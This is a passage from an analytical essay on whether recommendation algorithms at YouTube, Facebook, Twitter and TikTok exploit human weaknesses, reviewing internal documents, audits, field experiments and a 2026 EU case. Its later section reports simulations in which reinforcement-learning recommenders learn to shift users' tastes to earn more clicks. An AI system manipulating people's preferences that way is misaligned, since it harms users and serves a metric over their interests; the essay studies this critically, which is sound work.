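Some of the videos also appeared on YouTube Kids, an app with parental controls that YouTube had already launched. When newspapers asked about them in 2017, the company said they were extremely rare and that it removed them quickly. A rate of around one video in a hundred is arguably rare, but on a site of YouTube's size it still means a great many videos.

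The claim about speed is poorly supported. YouTube relied heavily on users to report videos and employees to review them. By May 2019, only 20.5% of the videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing were gone, and uploaders may have deleted some of those themselves. YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the rest, so about three in four were still open to anyone, an average of 942 days after upload.

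*YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), a later study of the channels behind such videos, gives examples such as horror parodies of Peppa Pig. These were still online in May 2022, two years after researchers published a list that included them.

It is unclear how many of these videos remain in 2026. The verdict against YouTube in Los Angeles that March doesn't help answer the question, because the court told jurors to disregard content. The old counts have also become a poor guide to new uploads. Papadamou and colleagues warned in 2019 that they saw no reason to expect the problem to fade on its own, given advances in automated production and the money to be made on YouTube. Software can now generate a whole cartoon from a written description, so uploaders no longer need even the stock animations that Bridle saw.

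### Did anyone invent the wrong heads?

Television producers already knew most of these techniques. Horne's list of what held preschoolers' attention includes animation, slapstick, repetition and games they could join in. Matching heads to bodies is one such game. Cooney's original proposal suggested surprise visits from the heroes of other programmes, such as Batman.

However, the Workshop's researchers had told producers that children became confused when familiar television characters appeared in an unfamiliar context. An experienced producer in 1969 might therefore have advised against putting Agnes into *Aladdin*. The mixtures might be a real surprise if they held children's attention, but the evidence that they did is thin. The *Aladdin* video's channel had very few views, and among the Elsagate-related videos that Papadamou and colleagues labelled, the suitable ones had substantially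 more views than the disturbing ones. These figures don't suggest that the software had found an unrecognized appetite for cruelty.

Taken as a whole, though, the 2017 videos were probably new in form. A television channel is unlikely to have commissioned thousands of near-identical mixtures, and at the Workshop somebody watched all of each completed programme before it went out. On YouTube, an uploader could publish a video that no adult had judged suitable for children, and the software could recommend it to a three-year-old.

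One objection is that people made all of these videos. They drew or stole the characters and typed the titles, and they did it for money. Even where a program assembled the videos, somebody wrote the program and chose the lists. Bridle later conceded much of this in *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children*, which describes many videos in which real people, including young children, acted out whatever the algorithm seemed to favor.

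The objection is right about who proposed the videos, but it leaves out how they were selected. An uploader who added "Finger Family" to a title usually did so because the phrase was already drawing views, and those views depended partly on what the software had recommended. If other videos had ranked well, the same uploader would have made those instead. No one had to want or even foresee the final mixture. Bridle compares the result to a notorious T-shirt that read "Keep Calm and Rape A Lot", which its sellers had produced by feeding an unchecked list of verbs into an image generator.

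Still, the recommender alone doesn't explain the format, because uploaders were trying to hold children's attention and deliberately imitated one another. Sellers who copy each other's popular toys can create fads without any software. Bridle didn't know where the wrong heads came from, and only speculated that they began with a harmless video that climbed the rankings. YouTube could check its records of upload dates and recommendations. If imitations multiplied only after the software began to promote the first few videos, the recommender helped to create the format. If they were already multiplying, it mainly distributed a fad that uploaders had started.

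## Outrage in ranked feeds

Outsiders can only guess how far YouTube's software shaped the wrong-heads videos, because the company holds the records. They know much more about Facebook because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Journalists used them to work out how Facebook's staff had set the numbers used to rank posts in its News Feed, where users spend most of their time on the site. Several employees had come to think that those numbers were making posts on Facebook angrier.

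### How a ranking formula works

The weighted score that Facebook's software gives each post is a sum. For each kind of action, such as a like or a comment, the software multiplies the predicted probability by a weight, which is a number that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Facebook has said its software can use more than 10,000 signals to make the predictions, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). It uses far fewer weights, and changing one can reorder a feed even if every prediction stays the same.

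Suppose the software has two posts for a user, a friend's photo of her vegetable garden and a post attacking a political party. The table gives invented figures for the number of actions the software would expect if it showed each post to 1,000 people like this user.

| | Garden photo | Attack on a party |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted likes | 100 | 40 |
| Predicted emoji reactions | 10 | 30 |
| Predicted long comments | 5 | 10 |
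| Score if every action counts 1 | 115 | 80 |
| Score if a reaction counts 5 | 155 | 200 |
| Score if a reaction counts 5 and a long comment 30 | 300 | 490 |

The photo ranks above the attack when every action has the same weight. If only the weight on reactions changes, the attack ranks higher once that weight passes 2.75. The formula doesn't include politics or anger, and the engineer who raised the weight might have been thinking of the hearts people leave under wedding photos.

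### The weights Facebook chose

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking software counted each of them as five likes, though the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like, so it probably signals a stronger response. People were also posting and talking to each other less, and Facebook wanted to reverse that.

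Early in 2018 Facebook reorganised the feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions". According to Metz's CNN report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff built the first version in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some posts a few more likes or comments than usual to estimate how much more people would post as a result. On the final scale a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30.

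The software then adjusted the total for how close the people involved were. It multiplied the points for interactions between members of the same group by 0.5 and those between strangers by 0.3. If only strangers argued under the attack in the table, its score would fall from 490 to 147, and the friend's photo would outrank it again. But if a friend reshared the attack and the user's own circle argued about it, the attack could keep most of its points. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material helped make angry voices louder.

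Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. The Wall Street Journal report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found a second motive in internal memos, which showed that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Both motives could be sincere. The researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to CNN that the surveys asked about types of interaction, not about what people's posts and comments contained. A furious comment earned the same 30 points as a kind one of the same length.

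### What staff, publishers and parties noticed

Soon after the emoji weights went up, an employee wrote that favouring "controversial" posts, including those that made users angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that this was possible.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that nearly all white people were supposedly "Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble spreading.

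BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had reason to dislike the new formula whatever it promoted. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. An infuriating story could produce both hostile comments and clicks, so this doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks.

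Political parties gave similar accounts. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from half negative posts to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the change in the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but ultimately "you use what works".

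The parties were describing their own conduct, and blaming an algorithm is more comfortable than admitting to enjoying the attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the digital security firm Constella Intelligence, which counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society over 15 months. The count began after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking formula. The Polish account is better evidence because it describes a team that changed its behaviour and gives the team's reason.

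### The weight on anger falls to zero

Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed treating the reactions differently, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide. In 2020 it reduced the weight of all the reactions to 1.5, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz quotes a July 2020 planning document in which staff consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

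Facebook's data scientists found that after angry reactions stopped counting in the feed's ranking, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. If angry reactions had been keeping people on Facebook, activity should have fallen somewhat.

Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that press coverage of these weights left out the "love" reaction, which had the same weight as "angry". People clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so "love" contributed about 25 times as many points. This is a good objection to the idea that Facebook designed its ranking to promote anger. It is weaker for political posts, because angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and hostile political material. It also leaves out comments, which counted six times as much as a reaction. In the invented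 example, the attack would still outscore the photo 340 to 270 if "angry" counted for zero points and "love" for two, as long as comments kept their 30 points.

People at Facebook therefore set the goal, the weights and the discounts for strangers. Nobody wrote down that hostile posts should gain, and the discounts suggest that the designers hoped for chats between friends. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook had already made this change for civic and health posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions measure. By then the company was knowingly keeping part of an effect that nobody had planned in 2018.

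### The audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, with what it would have contained under a different rule, which internal documents can't show. Twitter's software at the time predicted ten kinds of action, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. The baseline was a list of recent tweets from the accounts a user followed, which Twitter already offered as an alternative.

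Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking software would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether it attacked a political group, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because every participant rated both lists, the study compares two feeds for the same reader rather than for different groups of people.

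The ranked tweets were angrier than those in the plain list by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the plain-list tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling slightly worse about that side and slightly better about their own. When GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same tweets, the results were broadly similar.

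Participants valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the plain list overall (0.06), but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the plain list (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Spending more time on tweets that people value less comes close to the definition of an attention exploit, but these findings don't quite show that, because the extra time came from the whole feed and people valued only the political tweets less.

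Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked list, but it contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, so these readers may not regret seeing attacks on the other party. The third list drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement formula, and people might have chosen differently if they had been offered more civil posts.

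### Does outrage hold people, or only make them reply?

Many earlier studies counted shares and likes. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news organisations and politicians. Posts about the opposing political side were consistently more likely to be shared than posts about the author's own side. Language about opponents was associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as that for negative language, and 6.7 times as large as that for words that are both moral and emotional. But readers had chosen to follow these accounts, and people who follow a combative politician presumably like combative posts.

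The pattern also depends on events. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, a study of pro-Ukrainian posts around the 2022 Russian invasion, found that after the invasion expressions of solidarity with the author's own side drew 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter. Hostility towards the other side added 1% on Facebook and nothing measurable on Twitter. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports a similar shift in the United States in July 2024, after somebody tried to assassinate Donald Trump and after Joe Biden ended his campaign. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral and emotional wording on Chinese social media spread widely on some topics and could backfire on others. An editor who always chose hostile posts, or a formula with a fixed bonus for anger, would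 often misjudge what draws engagement. A formula that predicts comments can adapt, because its predictions change as people's behaviour does.

The psychologist William Brady and his colleagues propose that people have an inherited tendency to learn from material that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. In their account, ranking software optimized for attention shows people more of this material, and those who see it rewarded learn to produce it. Milli and colleagues set out to test this explanation. The Spanish parties' remark fits it. The finding by Lindström and colleagues that people post sooner when they get more likes fits too, if likes also teach people what to post.

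Experiments that change what people see are a better test of whether hostility holds attention. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports such an experiment, run on X without the company's help. Their browser extension sent each post to a language model, which looked for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down some people's feeds and added such posts to other people's. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

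People who saw less hostility felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Anger during scrolling changed by about 5 points out of 100 in the expected direction. But neither group changed its number of sessions, its time on X, or its rates of liking and resharing by a statistically significant amount, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The study could still have missed an effect on engagement, because people who saw more hostility had a reshare rate of 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

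In a much larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and lowered insults and moral outrage. Others added reliable news or posts that people in both parties would like. Across all five, time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

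The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The group shown less outrage did not report a significantly worse experience. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the same changes made across a whole platform might have larger effects. They would also change what people choose to post, which a browser extension cannot do.

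Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others as causal evidence that toxic content raises engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which live rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement produced more polarisation and more reading of extreme material than a neutral ranking did. Because the experiments combined the two features, they can't show how much either contributed. Large trials on Facebook and Instagram that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation.

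The evidence that outrage makes people reply and share is stronger than the evidence that it keeps them on the site. Accounts of the 2018 change differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook fell, as the company had predicted, while Metz describes an internal note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both may be right, if people spent less time on the rest of the site. Facebook's formula gave points for comments, and hostile posts scored well. A formula based only on time spent might have favoured other kinds of posts, such as cookery videos.

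### An old device that nobody asked for

Outrage in feeds is not a new kind of content. Attacks on opponents were a staple of the partisan press, and Luther and Melanchthon were selling them in 1523. The way some of it spreads may be new, because a reader who objects to a post can spread it by saying so, whereas an angry letter to a newspaper in 1898 did not send that day's edition to the writer's friends. Many of the people who commented on BuzzFeed's list were complaining about it, and Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to signal dislike, which would have led the software to show them more of the same.

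People also came up with the attacks. Half of the Polish party's posts were already negative before it adjusted the mix, and its staff meant to attack. The posts therefore don't count as an independent rediscovery the way AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts do. The software's contribution was to rank the attacks above milder posts. It did this using weights on a few kinds of click and a record of what people had clicked before, although nobody had programmed it to recognize attacks.

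The origin of the exploit still matters because the result was so different from the engineers' stated aim. They set out to measure friendly conversation, but within a year a publisher, several political parties and their own researchers were saying that the feed rewarded hostility. This supports part of the argument that Russell and others make about automated search, even though the human weakness involved was already familiar. Because it was familiar, an employee who knew how people quarrel could warn of the problem before the data came in.

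Exploiting weaknesses that nobody knows about is a much bigger step than amplifying outrage. Facebook's software could only promote posts that people had written, so it could exploit an unknown weakness only if someone had stumbled on it first or if the order of ordinary posts was enough to trigger it.

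## Personalised feeds and what they learn about each viewer

The best candidate for something only automated optimization can do is finding ordinary videos that will hold one person's attention and showing them in the order that holds it longest. People did similar things before software. A good bookseller remembers what a customer enjoyed, and a DJ watches the dance floor before choosing the next record. But a bookseller knows a few hundred customers and may see each one once a month. TikTok has more than a billion monthly users, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, and its software records a response from each one every few seconds.

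### Watching, skipping and trying something else

TikTok's main feed, called For You, fills the phone's screen with one short video at a time, and the user either watches it or swipes up to the next. Popular Science describes a leaked document from TikTok's engineers on how the software uses likes, comments and watch time. Watch time is the most plentiful of these signals because every video produces some. It is also easier to interpret on TikTok, where a swipe after one second is a response to the only video on the screen, than on a page with 20 thumbnails, where someone may not have noticed the ones she didn't click.

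Long watches are more ambiguous. A woman may watch a clip to the end because she enjoys it, because it appals her, or because she has put the phone down to cook. Interruptions like cooking will matter less as the record grows, since they won't coincide with the same kind of video every time. But if she always watches videos that appal her, a longer record will only give the software more evidence for showing them.

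The software also has to choose between showing what has worked before (exploitation) and testing something new (exploration). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer finishes half of all baking videos. There is a one in ten chance that she would love pottery and finish eight pottery videos in ten; otherwise she would finish only one in ten. Finding out takes three videos, during which she will finish, on average, about one video fewer than if the feed had kept showing baking. If she does love pottery, she will then finish three more videos in every ten than she would with baking. Given the odds, the expected gain makes up for the expected loss after 33 more videos.

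At the rate Narayanan gives for someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok, 33 videos take about six minutes. Someone who watches two films an evening would need more than two weeks to watch 33, so a film service has much less reason to take chances on what it recommends.

### What donated data show

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi et al., 2024) estimates how often TikTok's feed chose videos using what it had learned about a viewer. The data came from 347 users who gave researchers copies of their TikTok records, which European law entitles them to obtain. The estimate covers the first 1,000 videos for each of 220 of these users.

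Vombatkere and colleagues counted a video as exploitation if it was linked to something the user had already seen or done, and as exploration otherwise. For example, it might share a hashtag or a creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. Popular hashtags produce some links by chance, so they also swapped videos between users at random and applied the same rule. It classed 20% of the swapped videos as exploitation, compared with a little over half of the real ones. For five automated accounts that skipped, watched, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities, the figure was 31%. Allowing for chance, they concluded that 30% to 50% of the videos exploited the user's known interests.

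The matches were specific enough that a video labelled as exploitation in one user's feed would have earned that label in only about 17% of other users' feeds at the same position. Some users had far more personalised feeds than others, and the table compares 40 users from each end of the range.

| Average per user | Least personalised feeds | Most personalised feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as exploitation | 31% | 74% |
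| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from creators the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows influence personalisation the most. But they also used likes and follows to define what counts as exploitation, so people who like and follow a lot will tend to score higher even if the software uses neither signal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which signals matter most.

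The rule also misses matches on topics that are new to the viewer. If the software shows baking videos to a nurse because similar viewers watched them, and she has never seen a baking hashtag, the rule counts the first video as exploration. The 30% to 50% is an estimate of how often the feed repeats itself, and it may leave out much of what the software has inferred about a viewer.

Vombatkere and colleagues found no correlation between how specific a video was to a user and how long the user watched it. This is surprising if personal fit keeps people watching, but hashtags describe videos only crudely, so relying on them may have hidden a real link.

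Automated accounts allow a cleaner test of the signals, because researchers can make two accounts differ in only one respect. Vombatkere and colleagues describe two such investigations, which disagree. Boeker and Urman found that following a creator had the most influence and liking had the second most. The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 accounts and found that watch time alone was enough to personalise the feed. Accounts that lingered on videos about depression often got many more of them.

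*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment, and earlier findings reproduced poorly. When accounts liked videos, the feed at first became more varied, and only after about 1,000 videos did it concentrate strongly on what they had liked. When accounts showed interest by watching, the concentration grew steadily from the start. TikTok may have changed its software between the studies. The accounts also used TikTok's website, where likes and follows may not affect the feed.

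Automated accounts have no tastes, so they can show that a feed responds to a signal but not that it holds anyone's attention. The simulated toddler that Papadamou and colleagues ran on YouTube is even less informative on this point, because it clicked at random and gave the software nothing to learn.

### Narayanan's case for the swipe

Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce* that TikTok's algorithm doesn't explain why many users say the app knows them better than they know themselves. Leaked documents, outside studies and TikTok's own description all point to a standard recommender system of the kind its rivals use. He also finds it implausible that TikTok's engineers made a breakthrough that nobody else in a busy field knows about.

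He credits the design instead. His low engagement figures suggest that the software often picks badly even on TikTok. A bad choice is annoying on YouTube, where the user has to go back and look for another video, but on TikTok she swipes it away almost without noticing. Of two equally accurate systems, the one with the swipe would therefore feel cleverer.

Luck could strengthen the impression that a feed knows its viewer. If one video in a hundred matches something in a person's life by chance, someone who swipes through 300 in an evening will see about three uncanny matches and is unlikely to remember the rest.

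The design also lets TikTok explore more than its competitors, because a bad recommendation inconveniences the user so little. TikTok seems to guarantee every video a small audience and to show those that do well to successively larger ones. Narayanan thinks this is how it connects very strange niche videos with the people who like them. The software gives relatively little weight to how many followers a creator has. Narayanan says Instagram could easily make the same change, but its top creators would rebel because they would lose the benefit of followers they had gathered over years.

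His argument explains why rivals struggled to copy TikTok even though they could see its design. It is weaker as a claim about how much the algorithm matters, because he compared whole companies, which differ in many ways. Two companies can use the same kind of system but differ in how well they have tuned it and how much data they have. Exploration is also part of the algorithm, even if swiping makes it practical.

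Narayanan notes that a YouTube viewer has to choose a video, and there are some she would be embarrassed to choose. TikTok plays those same videos without her choosing them, and she watches. In the terms Kleinberg and colleagues use, swiping mostly removes the chance to object that a click gives her reflective self. The algorithm then learns from a record that contains more of her impulses, so the designers of the swipe had a large influence on what the algorithm could discover about its users, whether or not they meant to.

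### Turning the ranking off

Removing a ranking algorithm is the most direct way to measure what it contributes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election by moving a sample of consenting users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, and were less active on them, than users who kept the normal feeds.

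So ranking does account for part of the platforms' hold on users. But these users did not simply leave, and a chronological feed still has friends' news, notifications, likes and a page that never ends. The drop in time also reflects more than the loss of personalisation, because ranking brings forward posts that almost everyone finds interesting and pushes down accounts that post forty times a day. A feed ranked the same way for everybody might keep some of the lost time.

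People with the chronological feed saw more political material and more from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer posts with slurs or uncivil language on Facebook. After three months, their political knowledge and their views of the issues and the other party had not measurably changed.

Twitter's experiments found that the ranked feed increased time on the site, which agrees with the results of Guess and colleagues. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, time on Facebook barely changed, but that trial used a browser extension to rearrange feeds that the platforms had already personalised. Choosing the right few hundred posts may matter more than ordering them exactly right, although the studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

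Researchers could not run quite the same experiment on TikTok, because the newest posts from friends make a reasonable Facebook feed, but the newest uploads from strangers would be close to noise. A better test would show one group their normal feeds and show each person in a second group a feed that the software had chosen for somebody else. Both groups would see videos that had held other viewers' attention, but only the first would see videos matched to them. A third group could watch their own matched videos in a shuffled order, which would separate the effect of the order from that of the selection. Even a large difference would not prove an exploit, since people may simply enjoy better-matched videos more.

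Until a company runs a test like this, the evidence that personal matching keeps people on an app is mostly indirect. Studies so far show that TikTok personalises its feed and that ranking as a whole adds time on Facebook and Instagram, but not how much of that time comes from personal matching. The effect is plausible, and companies that test their products extensively have kept personal matching.

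### The Commission's case against the For You feed

European regulators have started to treat personalisation itself as a risk. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the feed appeared to violate the Digital Services Act through its "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

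The February findings concerned features such as notifications. A senior official said the new ones concerned the algorithm itself, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Officials told reporters this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that one such video may be harmless but hundreds in a row are not. This makes the case an unusually pure example of novelty in fit, because the complaint is about how the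 feed matches videos to viewers and repeats them, not about any individual video.

The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, this is because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. If this is right, the feed comes very close to the definition of an attention exploit, because someone can tell TikTok on reflection that she wants fewer videos about dieting and still be shown them because she keeps watching.

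TikTok called the European Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture and commitment to safety. Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* quotes the company as saying that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

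Outsiders can't yet judge who is right. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and earlier audits disagreed, which shows how much the method can matter. TikTok may have better evidence. According to an internal review described by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition and whether they also reduced viewing time.

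The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time to choose videos. In the donated data, people liked between 3% and 14% of what they saw, so for every 1,000 videos shown, a feed that learned only from likes would get perhaps 30 to 140 signals instead of 1,000. Its recommendations would probably get worse, at least for a while. People also press like on impulse, so likes would not perfectly reflect what they want on reflection. But it would be harder for the feed to learn from videos that people can't stop watching but would never have asked for.

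### Could a feed change what people like?

This section has so far assumed that a viewer's tastes stay fixed while the software learns them. Russell worries that the software could do better by changing those tastes, since a person with strong, simple tastes is easier to please than one with mild, varied ones.

What a recommender shows depends partly on how far ahead it optimizes. A short-sighted one picks whatever the user is most likely to click on next. One that uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise total reward over time, may accept a poor result now for better ones later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) report in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun using reinforcement learning.

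One definition of user tampering compares two policies, or rules for what to recommend in each situation. The first is the policy the software has learned. The second is the policy it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on people's tastes. If the two ever recommend different things, the software is exploiting its influence over the user.

To see whether this could happen, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user started with a set chance of clicking on each kind of post. For a "strong left" user, it was 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the others. They also built in a reaction reported in some studies of real people, in which seeing posts from the other side strengthens a person's existing views. Each opposing post made the user more likely to click on posts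 from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

A calculation shows why a recommender that plans ahead might get more clicks. Always recommending left-wing posts to the strong left user produces an average of 12 clicks from 30 posts. Suppose each right-wing post makes her 10% more likely than before to click on left-wing ones (an invented figure). After seven right-wing posts, her click rate on left-wing posts reaches its limit. Those seven posts get less than one click in total, but the remaining 23, all left-wing, get about 17, for a total of 18. A short-sighted recommender would never choose this sequence, because at every step a left-wing post is more likely to get a click.

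The software in the simulation learned much the same strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, then showed her mostly posts from the opposite side, and switched to posts from her own side for the second half. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users, including some who were not in its training, but not to the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise.

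Nobody programmed this sequence, but the researchers did program the weakness that made it work, which they took from published research. The result therefore shows that software can find a known weakness without instructions, but not that it can find weaknesses nobody knew about. A simple strategy that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the best source earned about as many clicks as the learned, manipulative one.

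In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, asked how a company might detect whether a new system would change users' tastes before releasing it. In their simulation, users' tastes could drift, and they tended to drift toward tastes that were easy for the feed to satisfy. Users with some tastes also chose more predictably, which made them more profitable to serve.

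Carroll and colleagues then scored each item a user chose against three sets of tastes. The first was the user's tastes at that moment, and this score is roughly what engagement measures. The second was the tastes the user started with. The third was the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Score by the user's… | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes |
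|---|---|---|---|
| tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system did best on engagement, the first row, so a company that watched only that measure would choose it. But its users ended up with items that had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-sighted system also changed people's tastes, though less, so making a recommender short-sighted only reduces the problem. The system with the penalty got somewhat less engagement but did much better on the other two rows. However, the penalty also discourages changes a person might welcome, such as coming to enjoy opera.

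The simulation gives little evidence of how common the problem is. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a system optimising for the long term would gain by shifting users' tastes, and they note that real settings may differ. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how far recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise describe their simulation as highly abstracted from a real platform. Neither study found a deployed system tampering with its users, nor did the experiments on real feeds described here.

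The Facebook and Instagram experiment is weak evidence against the idea that ranked feeds change their viewers, at least in politics, because switching off the ranking for three months left users' political attitudes unchanged. But those users had already spent years with ranked feeds, and three months may be too short to undo the effect. Political attitudes are also probably harder to change than tastes in videos.

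Tampering would be difficult to spot from outside even if it were common. A feed that shows a left-wing reader a run of right-wing posts may be provoking her or testing what she likes, since both involve showing her posts she is unlikely to click on. If her tastes narrow, the feed may be the cause, or she might have settled on a few interests anyway. A platform's users can also become more predictable as a group without anyone changing, if the unpredictable ones get bored and leave. Someone with access to the platform's own records could tell some of these explanations apart. A feed that is testing what a user likes should drop a topic once it has enough evidence that she dislikes it. If a feed keeps showing her posts it predicts with high confidence she will ignore, and then earns more from the posts that follow, that would be much harder to explain innocently.

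## Systems trained directly on human responses

Some systems choose their own actions, such as when to give a reward or which sentence to write next, and learn from how people respond. They can try something nobody has thought of, so they are a good place to look for evidence that automated search finds unrecorded weaknesses in people. A feed, by contrast, can choose only among things people have made, and even the simulated recommenders that learned to shift users' tastes picked from a fixed set of items.

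### An opponent trained on a model of its players

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built software that steers people's choices in simple games. Such software learns by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run on people, so the researchers used a three-step process instead.

1. They took records of people playing a game that wasn't trying to steer them, and fitted a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from what had happened so far.
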